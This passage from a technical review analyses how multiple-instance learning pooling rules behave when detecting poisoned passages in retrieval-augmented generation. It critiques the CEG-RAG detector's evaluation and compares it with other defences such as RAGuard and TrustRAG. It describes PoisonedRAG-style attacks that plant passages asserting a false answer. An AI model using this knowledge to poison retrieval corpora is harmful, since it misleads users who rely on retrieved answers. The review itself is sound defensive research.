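Top-k pooling averages the k highest passage scores, so k = 1 gives the maximum and k = n gives the mean. In training, the selected passages receive equal gradients and the rest receive none. Choosing k is hard because the number of poisoned passages varies between contexts and the operator does not know it. If k = 2 and a context contains only one poisoned passage, training raises a clean passage's score as strongly as the poisoned one's. If the context contains five, at least three of them receive no gradient.

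Selecting a few passages can also save memory. *MIL-BERT* (2026), a method for classifying long texts, first scores all the excerpts without storing the values needed for training, then runs the model again on the selected ones to compute the updates. Memory use therefore depends on k rather than the length of the text, but the method requires some extra computation. The memory savings could matter for a detector that trains a large cross-encoder on contexts of 50 passages, but would matter little for one that uses five.

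The mean, S = (s_1 + … + s_n)/n, gives every passage score the same gradient. In the example, training raises the scores of the four clean passages as strongly as that of passage 2. The detector can still learn, because training on clean contexts lowers the scores of the same kinds of passage, but the target is wrong when the witness rate is low. As under the collective assumption, perfect passage scores would give the bridge context only 0.2, and training could reduce the remaining loss only by raising the scores of clean passages.

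Larger contexts make the problem worse. With one passage at 0.9 and the others at 0.1, the mean over n passages is 0.1 + 0.8/n, which is 0.26 for five passages, 0.18 for ten and 0.14 for twenty. *Certainty Pooling for Multiple Instance Learning* (2020) describes how the many negative members of a large set overshadow the few positive ones, so the detector misses the set. Averaging features also weakens the training signal. Fujikawa and Sato's analysis implies that if a feature is active in only one of n passages, averaging makes its gradient n times smaller than taking the maximum does.

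Ilse and colleagues call the mean a bad choice for pooling scores but accept it for pooling features, where a later classifier can learn that a small shift in the average is significant. Averaging scores is reasonable when most of the passages in the context are poisoned, as they often are in the original PoisonedRAG experiments. A detector that averages scores could therefore do well in those experiments but miss an attack that plants a single passage.

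Wang, Li and Metze (2018), in *A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions*, tested the maximum and the mean on sound recordings. The training labels listed the sounds in each ten-second clip but not when they occurred, and the test checked each second separately. With the maximum, 49% of the detector's alarms were correct, and it found 28% of the sounds. With the mean, 36% of its alarms were correct, and it found 49% of the sounds. These errors are consistent with the pushes in the table, which would lead to too few flagged passages under the maximum and too many under the mean. However, sounds often last for several seconds, so the clips are more like a context with several poisoned passages than like the Veldin Bridge.

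### Noisy-OR

Noisy-OR treats each score as the probability that the passage is poisoned. If the passages are independent, the probability that all of them are clean is the product of the separate probabilities that each is clean. The context score is what remains:

S = 1 − (1 − s_1)(1 − s_2)…(1 − s_n).

For the bridge context this is 1 − 0.1 × 0.9⁴, or 0.93. Noisy-OR follows the standard assumption, as the maximum does, but it gives every passage some gradient during training. In a poisoned context, passages that already score highly get most of the gradient. In a clean context, the loss −log(1 − S) is the sum of −log(1 − s_i) over the passages, so training treats each passage as if it had its own "clean" label. This is justified because every passage in a clean context is clean.

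Noisy-OR can give a poisoned context a high score even when every passage in it has a middling score. Five passages at 0.41 give a context score of 0.93, the same as the example with one passage at 0.9. The loss is already small, so training does little to identify the poisoned passage. *Comparing the Max and Noisy-Or Pooling Functions in Multiple Instance Learning* (Wang, Li and Metze, 2018) describes an extreme case in speech recognition. A detector gave one speech sound a score of about 0.02 in each of 130 short stretches of a recording. Noisy-OR combined these scores into 0.93, so the detector had learned to report that the sound was present without locating it.

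The noisy-OR system had an error rate of 91.5% when recovering the sequence of speech sounds, compared with 40.7% for the maximum. In a separate test on everyday sounds, the two rules identified the sounds in a whole clip almost equally well, with F1 scores (which combine missed sounds and false alarms) of 49.6% and 50.1%. Noisy-OR can therefore produce good context scores from passage scores that are useless for deciding which passages to delete.

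Wang and colleagues attribute part of the failure to multiplying over large sets and conclude that noisy-OR suits only small ones. With only five passages, the rule is worth trying. They also object that neighbouring stretches of sound are not independent, and retrieved passages have the same problem. Because websites copy from one another, a retriever may return three near-identical versions of the same clean paragraph. If each scores 0.3, noisy-OR combines them into 0.66, although the second and third copies add no evidence. Removing near-duplicates before scoring would help.

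### Attention

Maximum, mean and noisy-OR are fixed formulas. Ilse and colleagues proposed learning the weights instead, in a method called *attention pooling*. It pools features, and the context vector is a weighted average:

z = a_1h_1 + a_2h_2 + … + a_nh_n.

A small neural network computes a raw score for each passage from its features, and a softmax turns the raw scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

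e_i = wᵀ tanh(V h_i), a_i = exp(e_i) / (exp(e_1) + … + exp(e_n)).

The matrix V and the vector w are learned, and tanh maps each number to a value between −1 and 1. If passage 2 has a raw score of 3 and the other four have 0, its weight is e³/(e³ + 4), or 0.83, and each of the others gets 0.04. A classifier then turns z into the context score. Training adjusts the weights, the features and the classifier together, and passages with larger weights have more influence on the learned features.

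Ilse and colleagues also proposed a gated form. Between −1 and 1, tanh is nearly a straight line, which could limit the patterns that the weights can express. The gate multiplies each tanh value by a second learned value between 0 and 1:

e_i = wᵀ [tanh(V h_i) ⊙ sigmoid(U h_i)],

where U is another learned matrix and ⊙ means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry. The gate can switch off part of the signal for some passages and keep it for others. It made little difference in the original experiments. On the colon images, plain and gated attention both reached an AUROC of 0.968, compared with 0.940 for averaged features. On the breast images the gated form scored 0.799 and the plain form 0.775, while averaged features had already reached 0.796. The clearest advantage of attention was on sets of digits with few training examples, where it beat both the maximum and the mean.

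A more serious weakness is that an attention weight is not a poison score. The weights sum to 1 in every context, so even in a clean context of five passages, at least one must have a weight of 0.2 or more. Ilse and colleagues treat the weights as a proxy for passage scores and show a colon image in which the heavily weighted patches largely match the epithelial cells, the cell type that makes an image positive, but the formula does not guarantee this match. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) warns that attention weights, which the standard assumption does not directly constrain, can lead to degenerate solutions. In *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning*, Raff and Holt (2023) found that attention pooling failed a test of whether it obeys that assumption.

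Using attention to average passage scores instead of features gives each passage a score again, but training can leave false alarms uncorrected. Suppose one passage in a clean context wrongly scores 0.9 and the other four score 0.1. Training can bring the context score down by lowering the 0.9 or by moving weight from that passage to the others. If it moves the weight, the context score looks right, but the passage still scores 0.9. Wang and colleagues predicted this from the gradients and then found it in their audio experiments, where attention wrongly flagged 3,309 one-second segments, compared with 1,253 when they used the maximum.

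They recommend a simpler weighted average, the *linear softmax*, in which each score serves as its own weight:

S = (s_1² + … + s_n²) / (s_1 + … + s_n).

For the bridge context, S is 0.65. In a poisoned context, training with this rule raises every score above half of S and lowers every score below it. Half of S is 0.33 here, so training would raise passage 2's score and lower the other four. Of the five rules in the sound experiments, the linear softmax had the best balance between missed sounds and false alarms. It found 42% of the sounds, and 46% of its alarms were correct. However, it depends on the poisoned passage already having a relatively high score. If the travel blog scored 0.9 and passage 2 scored 0.1, training would wrongly raise the blog's score and lower passage 2's.

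### When the number of passages changes

An operator can increase the number of retrieved passages from five to twenty without retraining the detector. Krishnakumar, Baglio and colleagues (2025) write in *Extreme Learning Machines for Attention-based Multiple Instance Learning in Whole-Slide Image Classification* that a pooling rule should ideally depend as little as possible on the number of items and still respond to a single positive item. The table repeats the earlier example with both context sizes. Each poisoned context has one poisoned passage, which scores 0.9, and every clean passage scores 0.1. The attention row shows a weighted average of the passage scores, with raw attention scores of 3 for the poisoned passage and 0 for the rest.

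| Rule | 5 passages, all clean | 5 passages, one poisoned | 20 passages, all clean | 20 passages, one poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Top-2 mean | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Mean | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Noisy-OR | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Attention | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.51 |

Noisy-OR can raise false alarms when a threshold chosen for small contexts is applied to larger ones. A threshold of 0.67 lies midway between the scores of the clean and poisoned contexts of five passages, but it flags the clean context of twenty. A threshold chosen for larger contexts can also cause misses in smaller ones. A threshold of 0.95 separates the two contexts of twenty but would miss the poisoned context of five. Both errors depend on how low the clean passages score. If training brought those scores down to 0.01, five clean passages would give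 a context score of 0.05 and twenty would give 0.18, so a wide range of thresholds would work for both sizes.

A threshold of 0.18, midway between the mean scores of the two five-passage contexts, is too high to detect the poisoned context of twenty. Choosing a new threshold helps only partly. If the clean scores vary independently, going from five passages to twenty halves the random variation in their mean but cuts the gap between clean and poisoned contexts to a quarter, so the gap is half as large relative to that variation.

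Attention behaves more like the mean as the context grows. In the example, the poisoned passage's weight falls from 0.83 with five passages to 0.51 with twenty and 0.29 with fifty. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that when the raw scores have fixed limits, every weight must shrink in proportion to 1/n as the number of items n grows. The raw scores in Ilse and colleagues' formula have fixed limits because each tanh value lies between −1 and 1 and w does not change after training. In the paper's experiment, a model trained on sets of at most 16 items spreads its weights more evenly on larger sets.

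The maximum appears unaffected by context size in the table only because every clean passage there scores exactly 0.1. Real scores vary, so a context with more passages is more likely to include a clean one with an unusually high score. If errors are independent, the earlier detector, which wrongly flags 5% of clean passages, would flag 23% of clean contexts with five passages, 64% of those with twenty and 92% of those with fifty. To keep the rate for contexts at 5%, it can flag at most about 1.0% of clean passages when there are five and 0.26% when there are twenty. The top-k mean with a fixed k has the same problem to a lesser degree, since several clean passages must score highly together.

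The operator can retrain on the larger contexts, but the evidence on how well that works is mixed. *Multi-Instance Causal Representation Learning for Instance Label Prediction and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) reports that all the methods it compared got worse at classifying individual members as the sets grew. Ilse and colleagues argue that larger sets generally make learning easier because each negative set supplies more members that are certainly negative. However, their sets contained randomly chosen digits, so a larger positive set would usually contain more nines as well. If an attacker plants only one passage for the bridge question, retrieving twenty passages instead of five lowers the witness rate from 1/5 to 1/20. The larger contexts still supply more certain negatives, but each positive label gives less information about which passage is poisoned.

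If retraining is impractical, the operator can still choose a new threshold using clean contexts of the new size. This controls false alarms under any of the rules, provided those contexts resemble live traffic, but it cannot restore the separation between clean and poisoned contexts that is lost with the mean and attention.

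## A detector trained on reranker activations

Moradi and colleagues presented CEG-RAG (Cross-Encoder Guardian RAG), which applies multiple-instance learning to poisoned contexts, at the Canadian Conference on Artificial Intelligence in May 2026. The detector learns from context-level labels and takes as input numbers that a reranker already computes when it judges each passage's relevance. It caught most of the poisoned contexts in their tests. It is harder to tell how much multiple-instance learning contributed, mainly because the attack planted five passages for every targeted question.

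### From retrieval to repair

According to the notes published with the code, CyberScienceLab's *Cross-Encoder Reranker Signals for Robust RAG Defense Against Poisoning Attacks*, the Contriever retriever fetches candidate passages and a cross-encoder reranker then reorders them.

The reranker's input starts with a special marker, the classification token. As the text passes through the model's layers, the vector at this position takes in information from both the question and the passage. A reranker normally converts the final version of this vector into a single relevance score and discards the vector, but CEG-RAG keeps it as the features for that question and passage.

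The relevance score alone would be a poor indicator of poison, since attackers write planted passages to look relevant. Passages 1 and 2 in the Veldin Bridge context could have the same relevance score but very different vectors, because each vector contains hundreds of numbers. The detector has to learn which of those differences indicate poison. Some may reflect superficial features of the text, such as the copy of the target question that PoisonedRAG's released code puts at the start of each planted passage.

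A MIL detector takes the vectors for one context and produces a poison score for each passage and a decision on the whole context. If the detector flags a context, CEG-RAG *repairs* it before the generator runs. It removes the passages with high poison scores and moves up lower-ranked candidates from the same retrieval, so the number of passages stays the same. The generator, Llama 3 8B Instruct, receives the top three passages.

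For the bridge question, suppose the reranker puts passage 2 first, followed by the town history, the travel blog and the engineering article. Without a defence, the generator would receive the first three. If the detector flags the context and gives only passage 2 a high score, the engineering article moves into third place. The generator then receives the dates 1931 and 1932 but not 1947. The repair removes the attack, but the blogger's mistake could still lead to a wrong answer.

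Repair is harder when the attacker has planted five passages and all five rank at the top. Removing the first three moves the other two up, so the detector must score the replacements too. The system must also have retrieved at least eight passages to have three clean ones left.

*Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had already introduced RAGuard, a defence that refills the context in much the same way. RAGuard retrieves more passages than the generator needs. It splits each passage in two and removes the passage if either half has unusually high perplexity, if the halves differ unusually in perplexity, or if the passage is unusually similar to the question. The generator receives the best of the remaining passages.

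RAGuard (Cheng et al.) filters passages for every question, whereas CEG-RAG does so only after flagging the context, which can spare clean contexts. Kumar and Sahaym found that their re-implementation of RAGuard wrongly flagged 9.8% of clean passages. If those errors were independent, the filter would remove at least one passage from about 40% of clean five-passage contexts. In CEG-RAG, a clean passage with a high score stays unless the whole context is flagged. Even then, the generator receives lower-ranked passages rather than an empty context.

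The method should also add little computation, because the reranker has already done most of what is needed and CEG-RAG makes no extra calls to a language model. For comparison, Kumar and Sahaym measured an average of 487 milliseconds per question for RAGuard (Cheng et al.) and 125 for the first stage of TrustRAG on a desktop processor. CyberScienceLab gives no timings for CEG-RAG. An operator needs access to the reranker's internal vectors, so hosted rerankers that return only scores cannot be used.

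In its notes, CyberScienceLab says only that the passage scores are learned through "the MIL mechanism", without specifying the aggregation rule, loss function or thresholds. The aggregation rule would matter most when a large context contains a single poisoned passage, which averaging tends to miss.

### The test and its results

Moradi and colleagues tested CEG-RAG on the same three question sets as PoisonedRAG. They sampled 4,000 questions from each set and built the knowledge base from the evidence passages that came with those questions. They then chose 2,000 of the questions as targets and planted five passages for each, all supporting the same false answer, for a total of 10,000 poisoned passages per dataset.

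Poison is far more common in this knowledge base than in the original PoisonedRAG experiments, which planted 500 passages among 2.7 million clean ones on NQ. If each of the 4,000 questions contributed ten clean passages, for instance, one passage in five would be poisoned. The small collection could make repair easier, because a passage with the right answer has fewer competitors, or harder, because there are fewer other passages on the same subject to serve as replacements.

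The table gives the results after training. The figures come from CyberScienceLab, except those in the last column, which show the share of questions left after subtracting those that got the attacker's answer and those that got the correct answer.

| Dataset | Poisoned contexts flagged | Poisoned passages found | ASR after repair | Correct after repair | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | 98.33% | 97.64% | 11.20% | 50.00% | 38.80% |
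| NQ | 95.07% | 94.04% | 6.30% | 41.06% | 52.64% |
| HotpotQA | 85.00% | 88.40% | 16.28% | 13.95% | 69.77% |

These detection rates are high, but they are hard to judge without the false-positive rates. Moradi and colleagues call those rates "very low" in their abstract, and CyberScienceLab calls them "relatively low" in its notes, but neither gives a number. If one context in 1,000 were poisoned, the NQ detector would raise about 95 correct alarms per 100,000 questions, along with about 100 false ones at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, or 2,000 at 2%. A false alarm does less harm when the system repairs the context than when it refuses to answer, but the repair may still replace good passages with worse ones.

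In the HotpotQA row, the detector found 88.4% of the poisoned passages but flagged only 85.0% of the poisoned contexts. This suggests that it doesn't flag a context whenever it flags one of the passages, as it would if it took the maximum passage score and used the same threshold for passages and contexts. Under that rule, if there were 100 poisoned contexts with five poisoned passages each, missing 15 contexts would mean missing all 75 of their poisoned passages, so the detector could find at most 85% of the poisoned passages.

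If both rates come from the same contexts, at least one of these assumptions must be wrong. The detector may use separate thresholds or a different aggregation rule, or Moradi and colleagues may have counted passages only in contexts that it flagged. The missed contexts may also have contained fewer poisoned passages than the others. That would be the most worrying explanation, because it would mean the detector performs worse when the witness rate falls.

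Judging from the arithmetic, the HotpotQA repair figures may also come from a very small test. The ASR of 16.28% equals 7 questions out of 43, and the accuracy of 13.95% equals 6 out of 43, though a multiple of 43 would fit equally well. With 43 questions, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 8% to 30% for the ASR and from 7% to 27% for accuracy. No whole number out of 43 gives a detection rate of 85.00%, so the detection test apparently used other contexts or a larger set.

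### An implied starting rate of 100%

Moradi and colleagues report that CEG-RAG reduces ASR by an average of 88.74%. The reductions for the three datasets are 88.8%, 93.7% and 83.72%, and each is exactly 100 minus the ASR after repair. The starting ASR must therefore have been 100% on all three, whether the reductions are in percentage points (11.2 + 88.8 = 100 for the first dataset) or relative to the starting rate (11.2 ÷ 0.112 = 100).

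An attack that always succeeds is unusual. It is possible here, since five planted passages can easily fill the three places in the context, and Zou and colleagues reached 100% on NQ when all five retrieved passages were poisoned. But other experiments make it look unlikely for three whole datasets. In *ShieldRAG* (2026), a defence tested with the closely related Llama 3.1 8B, a mixture of attacks succeeded on 64–88% of questions with five poisoned documents per question and no defence. CEG-RAG's pipeline also includes a reranker, and Yang and colleagues found that reranking greatly weakened PoisonedRAG.

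More likely, Moradi and colleagues tested repair only on contexts where the attack had already worked. They selected the training data this way, since CyberScienceLab describes the training files as "attack-successful". It does not describe the test files that way, so the selection of test contexts is an inference. They may instead have assumed a starting rate of 100% without measuring it.

If they did select successful attacks, the results measure how often CEG-RAG stops an attack that would otherwise succeed. An operator would see a smaller drop in ASR. For example, if 35% of attacks succeeded before the operator installed CEG-RAG, stopping 88.74% of those would lower ASR by 31 percentage points, to about 4%.

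Selecting only successful attacks also hides any harm the defence causes. Suppose the system correctly answers 1931 even though passage 2 is in the context. Repair might mistakenly remove the town history and leave passage 2, and the answer could change to 1947. A test limited to successful attacks would never include this question. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, found that existing defences fail this way on NQ and HotpotQA. The defences stopped some attacks but also led the system to give the attacker's answer to questions it had answered differently without them.

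The detection rates may have the same limitation. Successful attacks may be easier to detect, either because they contain more poisoned passages or because those passages state the false answer more clearly.

### What repair recovers

Some attacks survive because the detector misses the poisoned context, and others because repair fails. The published rates allow a rough estimate of each, assuming that every attack succeeded before repair and that the detection and repair tests used similar contexts. On HotpotQA, the detector missed 15.0% of poisoned contexts, which would account for nearly all of the 16.3% ASR after repair. On NQ, missed contexts would account for 4.9 percentage points of the 6.3% ASR after repair.

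On MS MARCO, by contrast, missed contexts would account for only 1.7 of the 11.2 points. The other 9.5 would come from contexts that the detector flagged but CEG-RAG failed to repair. A poisoned passage may have survived, or a replacement may have been poisoned. Some cases might be scoring errors, because an answer can mention 1947 while rejecting it. Dahal and Xiong separate mentions of the attacker's answer from endorsements of it, and found that the choice of criterion can change which defence ranks best.

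On the same assumptions, refusing to answer whenever the detector flagged a context would have left an ASR of 1.7% on MS MARCO, 4.9% on NQ and 15.0% on HotpotQA. Repair leaves a slightly higher ASR on NQ and HotpotQA and a clearly higher one on MS MARCO, but it lets the system answer some questions correctly. On MS MARCO, it recovers half of the correct answers but raises ASR by 9.5 points, a trade-off many operators would probably accept.

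On HotpotQA, only 14% of answers were correct after repair. About 70% of the time, the system either refused to answer or gave a wrong answer other than the attacker's. HotpotQA questions need several pieces of evidence, and three passages leave little room for them, especially if one passage is poisoned or is an irrelevant replacement.

Accuracy after repair may be low because the questions on which an attack succeeded are harder than average, for example because little correct text is available or because the model cannot answer correctly without retrieved text. The most useful comparison would be the system's accuracy on the same questions before poisoning. If it answered only 16% of these HotpotQA questions correctly with clean passages, then 14% after repair would be a nearly complete recovery, whereas a baseline of 60% would mean that repair failed to recover most of the correct answers.

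Dahal and Xiong propose a test that would settle this by running every question with and without poison, in each case both with and without the defence. For the bridge question, the clean run without the defence shows whether the system could have answered 1931 at all. The clean run with the defence shows whether CEG-RAG damages a good context, and comparing the two poisoned runs shows what CEG-RAG changes during an attack.

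Results for other defences suggest that higher accuracy is possible under attack. *ShieldRAG* had an accuracy of 85% and an ASR of 2% on NQ with five PoisonedRAG documents per question, compared with 41% and 6% for CEG-RAG. *GuardRAG* had an average ASR of 0.8% on NQ, 4.0% on HotpotQA and 8.0% on MS MARCO under the same type of attack. These figures cannot be used to rank the three defences because the systems used different generators and test questions. CEG-RAG's test was also harder in one respect if it contained only successful attacks.

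### Other rerankers and other defences

Moradi and colleagues repeated their experiments with three rerankers: BGE, mGTE and MS-MARCO MiniLM. CyberScienceLab reports that detection remained strong and ASR low with all three, while the results of repair varied somewhat. This suggests that the useful information is not specific to one reranker. But an operator who switches from BGE to MiniLM would probably still need to retrain the detector, because different models arrange information differently in their vectors.

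Variation in repair is unsurprising because the reranker also chooses the replacement passages. If one reranker ranks the engineering article fourth and another ranks the page about a different bridge fourth, the generator receives different evidence even when both detectors correctly remove passage 2.

They also varied the number of passages passed to the generator and found that performance was stable over what CyberScienceLab calls a broad range. This shows that the system does not depend on using exactly three passages. But the attack still planted five passages per question, so the test does not show how the detector would perform if the attacker planted only one.

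Moradi and colleagues then compared CEG-RAG with four existing defences: RAGuard (Cheng et al.), TrustRAG, GMTP and RobustRAG. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Zhan et al., 2025) clusters passages to find suspicious ones. *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (Kim, Kim et al., 2025) looks for words that strongly influence the retriever but to which a language model assigns a low probability in context. RobustRAG has the generator answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers.

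CyberScienceLab reports that CEG-RAG had the lowest ASR on all three datasets. It calls CEG-RAG's accuracy only "competitive", particularly on MS MARCO and NQ, which suggests that at least one other defence recovered more correct answers on HotpotQA.

The comparison favours CEG-RAG in several ways. It was trained on PoisonedRAG's passages and tested on more of them, while the other four defences do not learn from examples of poison. RAGuard (Cheng et al.), for instance, sets its thresholds using a sample of the knowledge base. Some of CEG-RAG's advantage may therefore come from having seen the attack before. A fairer test would include another detector trained on the same poison, or use an attack absent from CEG-RAG's training data.

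Some of the other defences are also poorly suited to this attack. RobustRAG needs most of its separate answers to be right, but five planted passages can take all three places in the context. GMTP works best on poison that an attacker has optimised word by word against the retriever. CyberScienceLab's file names suggest that a GPT model wrote the poison, in which case much of the text would be fluent and GMTP would have fewer odd words to find.

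Differences in false-positive rates could also matter, because a defence can lower its ASR by deleting more text. In Kumar and Sahaym's tests on four collections, the first stage of TrustRAG wrongly flagged 24.4% of clean passages, compared with 9.8% for RAGuard (Cheng et al.). ASR comparisons are therefore most informative when all the defences have the same false-positive rate.

### Isolating the benefit of multiple-instance learning

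CEG-RAG combines a new source of features with a method for learning from coarse labels. Its results support the features more clearly than the learning method, because planting five passages per question probably gives most poisoned contexts a high witness rate. If CEG-RAG's training contexts contain only five passages, nearly all the passages in a poisoned context are probably planted, as they were in the original PoisonedRAG experiments on NQ. The context's label is then correct for nearly every passage in it, and the task is close to ordinary supervised learning.

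This is also an inference, because CyberScienceLab does not give the number of passages in a training context. Five poisoned passages would be all of a five-passage context, half of a ten-passage one and a quarter of a twenty-passage one. The detector would have to learn much more beyond what the context-level label provides in the last case than in the first, where every passage is poisoned.

Training only on successful attacks probably raises the witness rate further, because attacks with fewer poisoned passages tend to fail more often. Suppose that contexts with one, three and five poisoned passages out of five are equally common, so the average witness rate is 0.60. Zou and colleagues measured success rates of 48%, 84% and 100% for these three cases on NQ. Keeping only the successful attacks at those rates would raise the average to 0.69.

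The most direct check would be to train an ordinary classifier on the same reranker vectors, with each passage given its context's label. If this classifier matched CEG-RAG, then CEG-RAG's performance would come mostly from the vectors, and multiple-instance learning (MIL) would have added little. This is plausible because copying labels in this way matched the best MIL methods in older tests on other kinds of data when the witness rate exceeded 50%.

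A second classifier could be trained on correct passage labels, which Moradi and colleagues could easily obtain because they planted the poison themselves. Comparing it with CEG-RAG would show how much accuracy is lost by training on context labels instead. A small loss would reassure operators who can label contexts but not passages, while a large one might justify paying someone to label a few hundred passages.

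Both comparisons would be more informative if the attacker planted only one passage per question. In a ten-passage context, nine of the copied labels would then be wrong instead of five. If CEG-RAG kept finding the poisoned passage while the classifier trained on copied labels did not, that would be strong evidence for multiple-instance learning.

*RevPRAG* has already tested a detector with different numbers of poisoned passages among five retrieved ones on HotpotQA, and reported high detection rates and low false-positive rates throughout. But that detector classifies the generator's internal activations while the generator answers, so it doesn't have to identify which passage a context label refers to.

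A test with one planted passage should include failed attacks. With one poisoned document per question and no defence, the mixture of attacks in *ShieldRAG* succeeded on only 20–33% of questions. Keeping only the successful attacks would discard most of the poisoned contexts, and those left might be unusually easy to detect.

Any such test should also use labels like those an operator could collect. Moradi and colleagues knew where the poison was, so they could label every context correctly and then withhold the passage labels from the detector. An operator working from incident reports would miss some attacks. If 10% of 2,000 poisoned contexts were wrongly labelled clean, and each contained all five planted passages, the training data would include 1,000 poisoned passages as examples of clean text.

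## Whether context labels can identify the poisoned passage

A detector can classify every context correctly and still flag the wrong passage. Context labels only indicate whether a set of passages contains a poisoned one, so training cannot correct a wrong choice of passage that fits the labels equally well. This matters most for a system that deletes the flagged passage and answers from the rest, because it may delete a good passage and keep the poisoned one.

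### Two suspects and one set of labels

Suppose the retriever returns passage 2, the planted paragraph that dates the Veldin Bridge to 1947, only for questions about the bridge's opening. It returns passage 5, the harmless page about a different bridge, for the same questions and no others. It also returns the other three passages for other questions, in contexts that the operator has labelled clean. Those labels rule out the three passages, leaving passages 2 and 5 as candidates.

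Three rules now fit the training labels: flag the planted paragraph, flag the other-bridge page, or flag both.

| Context contains | Correct label | Flag the planted paragraph | Flag the other-bridge page | Flag both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both suspects (training) | Poisoned | Poisoned | Poisoned | Poisoned |
| Neither suspect (training) | Clean | Clean | Clean | Clean |
| Only the other-bridge page (new) | Clean | Clean | Poisoned | Poisoned |
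| Only the planted paragraph (new) | Poisoned | Poisoned | Clean | Poisoned |

Even a million more contexts like those in the training set would not distinguish the three rules, and all three would be 100% accurate on a test set collected in the same way. But a detector that flags only the page about the other bridge would always delete that page and pass the false date to the generator.

The most useful extra example is a clean context that contains the other-bridge page, because it eliminates both wrong rules. A poisoned context without that page is less useful because it eliminates the rule that flags only the page but not the rule that flags both passages.

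An operator may be able to create the clean context by asking the bridge question against a trusted copy of the knowledge base from before the attack. The retriever would probably still return the other-bridge page, but it could not return the planted paragraph. A passage label on the other-bridge page would also identify the poisoned passage. The operator could also run the generator with one suspect removed at a time, which would identify the poisoned passage if removing passage 2 changes the answer to 1931 and removing passage 5 does not.

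### How many labelled contexts are enough

More data does help a detector classify contexts, and large contexts are less of an obstacle than they might seem. In *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class*, Sabato and Tishby study how the number of labelled sets a learner needs grows with the size of the sets. They use the *VC dimension*, which measures how flexible a family of rules is. It is the size of the largest collection of examples that the family can label in every possible way, and the number of training examples needed grows roughly in proportion to it. If the passage rules have VC dimension d and no context has more than r passages, the resulting context rules have a VC dimension of at most

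max{16, 2d log₂(2er)},

where e is about 2.718. With d = 10, the limit is 95 for contexts of five passages and 162 for contexts of fifty. Retrieving ten times as many passages therefore raises it by only about 70%.

This result holds however strongly the passages within a context depend on each other, but the contexts themselves must be drawn independently from one source. The guarantee applies only to new contexts from that source.

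The guarantee also covers only the context label. Sabato and Tishby point out that a learner cannot, in general, find an accurate rule for single members from labelled sets. In their counterexample, every set contains both a positive and a negative member, so every label is positive and the learner cannot tell which member is which. The bridge example also has clean contexts, but they contain neither suspect, so they do not help choose between them.

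### Harmless passages must also appear in clean contexts

Doran and Ray (2016), in *Multiple-Instance Learning from Distributions*, give conditions under which set labels are enough to learn a rule for single members. In their example, a learner must work out what a spoon is from photographs labelled only by whether they contain one. If spoons and forks always appear together, the learner cannot tell which object the label refers to. Adding photographs of forks without spoons would resolve the ambiguity.

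Applied to retrieval, their main condition is that every harmless passage x must sometimes come from a clean context:

Pr(the context is clean | passage x came from it) ≥ γ, with γ greater than 0.

Poisoned passages, for their part, must never come from contexts labelled clean. Under these conditions, the number of examples that is enough to learn a good passage rule grows in proportion to

(1/(εγ)) × [d log(1/(εγ)) + log(1/δ)].

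Here ε is the acceptable error rate on passages, and δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding that rate. Each example is one passage, drawn from a freshly sampled context and given that context's label. With d = 10 and both ε and δ at 0.05, lowering γ from 0.5 to 0.01 makes the expression about 100 times larger. The harmless passage that appears least often in clean contexts determines γ, which is zero in the bridge example.

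To get this result, the learner considers only the rules that flag nothing in the clean contexts and picks the one that flags the most passages in the poisoned contexts. In the bridge example, it would flag both suspect passages, removing the poison but also a harmless page.

Doran and Ray also show that a good passage rule gives a good context rule. If the context rule flags a context whenever the passage rule flags any passage in it, the context error rate is at most the passage error rate times the largest number of passages in a context. A 1% error rate on passages therefore means at most 5% on contexts of five. A good context rule does not guarantee a good passage rule, since the rule that flags the wrong page in the bridge example makes no context errors.

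The theorem still holds if some contexts labelled "poisoned" contain no poison, because it already allows for harmless passages with a "poisoned" label. But it requires contexts labelled "clean" to be free of poison, and effect labels violate this requirement whenever an attack fails.

### Retrieved passages are not independent

According to *In-Context Multiple Instance Learning* (2026), the original formulation of MIL assumed that the members of a set are statistically independent. If they are independent draws from one distribution, the spoon-and-fork problem disappears, because each item in a pair will eventually appear without the other. Doran and Ray calculate that γ is then p^(r−1), where p is the share of harmless members and r is the size of the set. With 1% of passages poisoned, γ would be 0.96 for contexts of five passages and 0.61 for contexts of fifty.

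Retrieved passages violate this assumption because the retriever chooses them all for the same question. An attacker who plants several passages for one question also wants the retriever to return them together. Harmless passages about a subject the attacker targets may rarely appear in clean contexts.

Full independence is not necessary, however. Doran and Ray let every context have its own distribution of passages. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* proves a related result for sets whose members depend strongly on one another. The result requires a fixed limit on how much more often any group of harmless members appears in positive sets than in negative ones. A harmless page that appears in 99 poisoned contexts for every clean one would meet this condition if the limit were at least 99, but one that appears only in poisoned contexts would violate any limit.

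An operator without passage labels can partly check whether context labels can identify the poisoned passage by counting how often each passage from the poisoned contexts also appears in clean ones. Passages with a count of zero remain candidates. If the clean labels are right, these should include the poisoned passage, along with any harmless passages that appeared only alongside it. In the bridge example, passages 2 and 5 would remain. If most poisoned contexts have several candidates, the labels alone are unlikely to identify the poisoned passage.

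Counting exact copies is stricter than necessary, because a detector uses passages' features. If clean contexts contain pages about other bridges with features similar to those of passage 5, a simple rule would have trouble flagging passage 5 without flagging those pages too. Such similarity may have helped CEG-RAG, whose test targeted half of the questions in each dataset. If Moradi and colleagues chose the targets at random, the harmless passages for targeted and untargeted questions would be similar as groups, even if few passages appeared in both. The two groups would not be balanced in this way if an attacker targeted only questions about one company or one election.

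### Detector designs that can learn passage rules

Some designs score single members poorly even with suitable data. In *Are Multiple Instance Learning Algorithms Learnable for Instances?*, Jang and Kwon (2024) analysed several neural designs, assuming each can learn to classify whole sets. They call a design learnable for members if, with enough data, it is very likely to come close to the lowest error rate its member rules can achieve.

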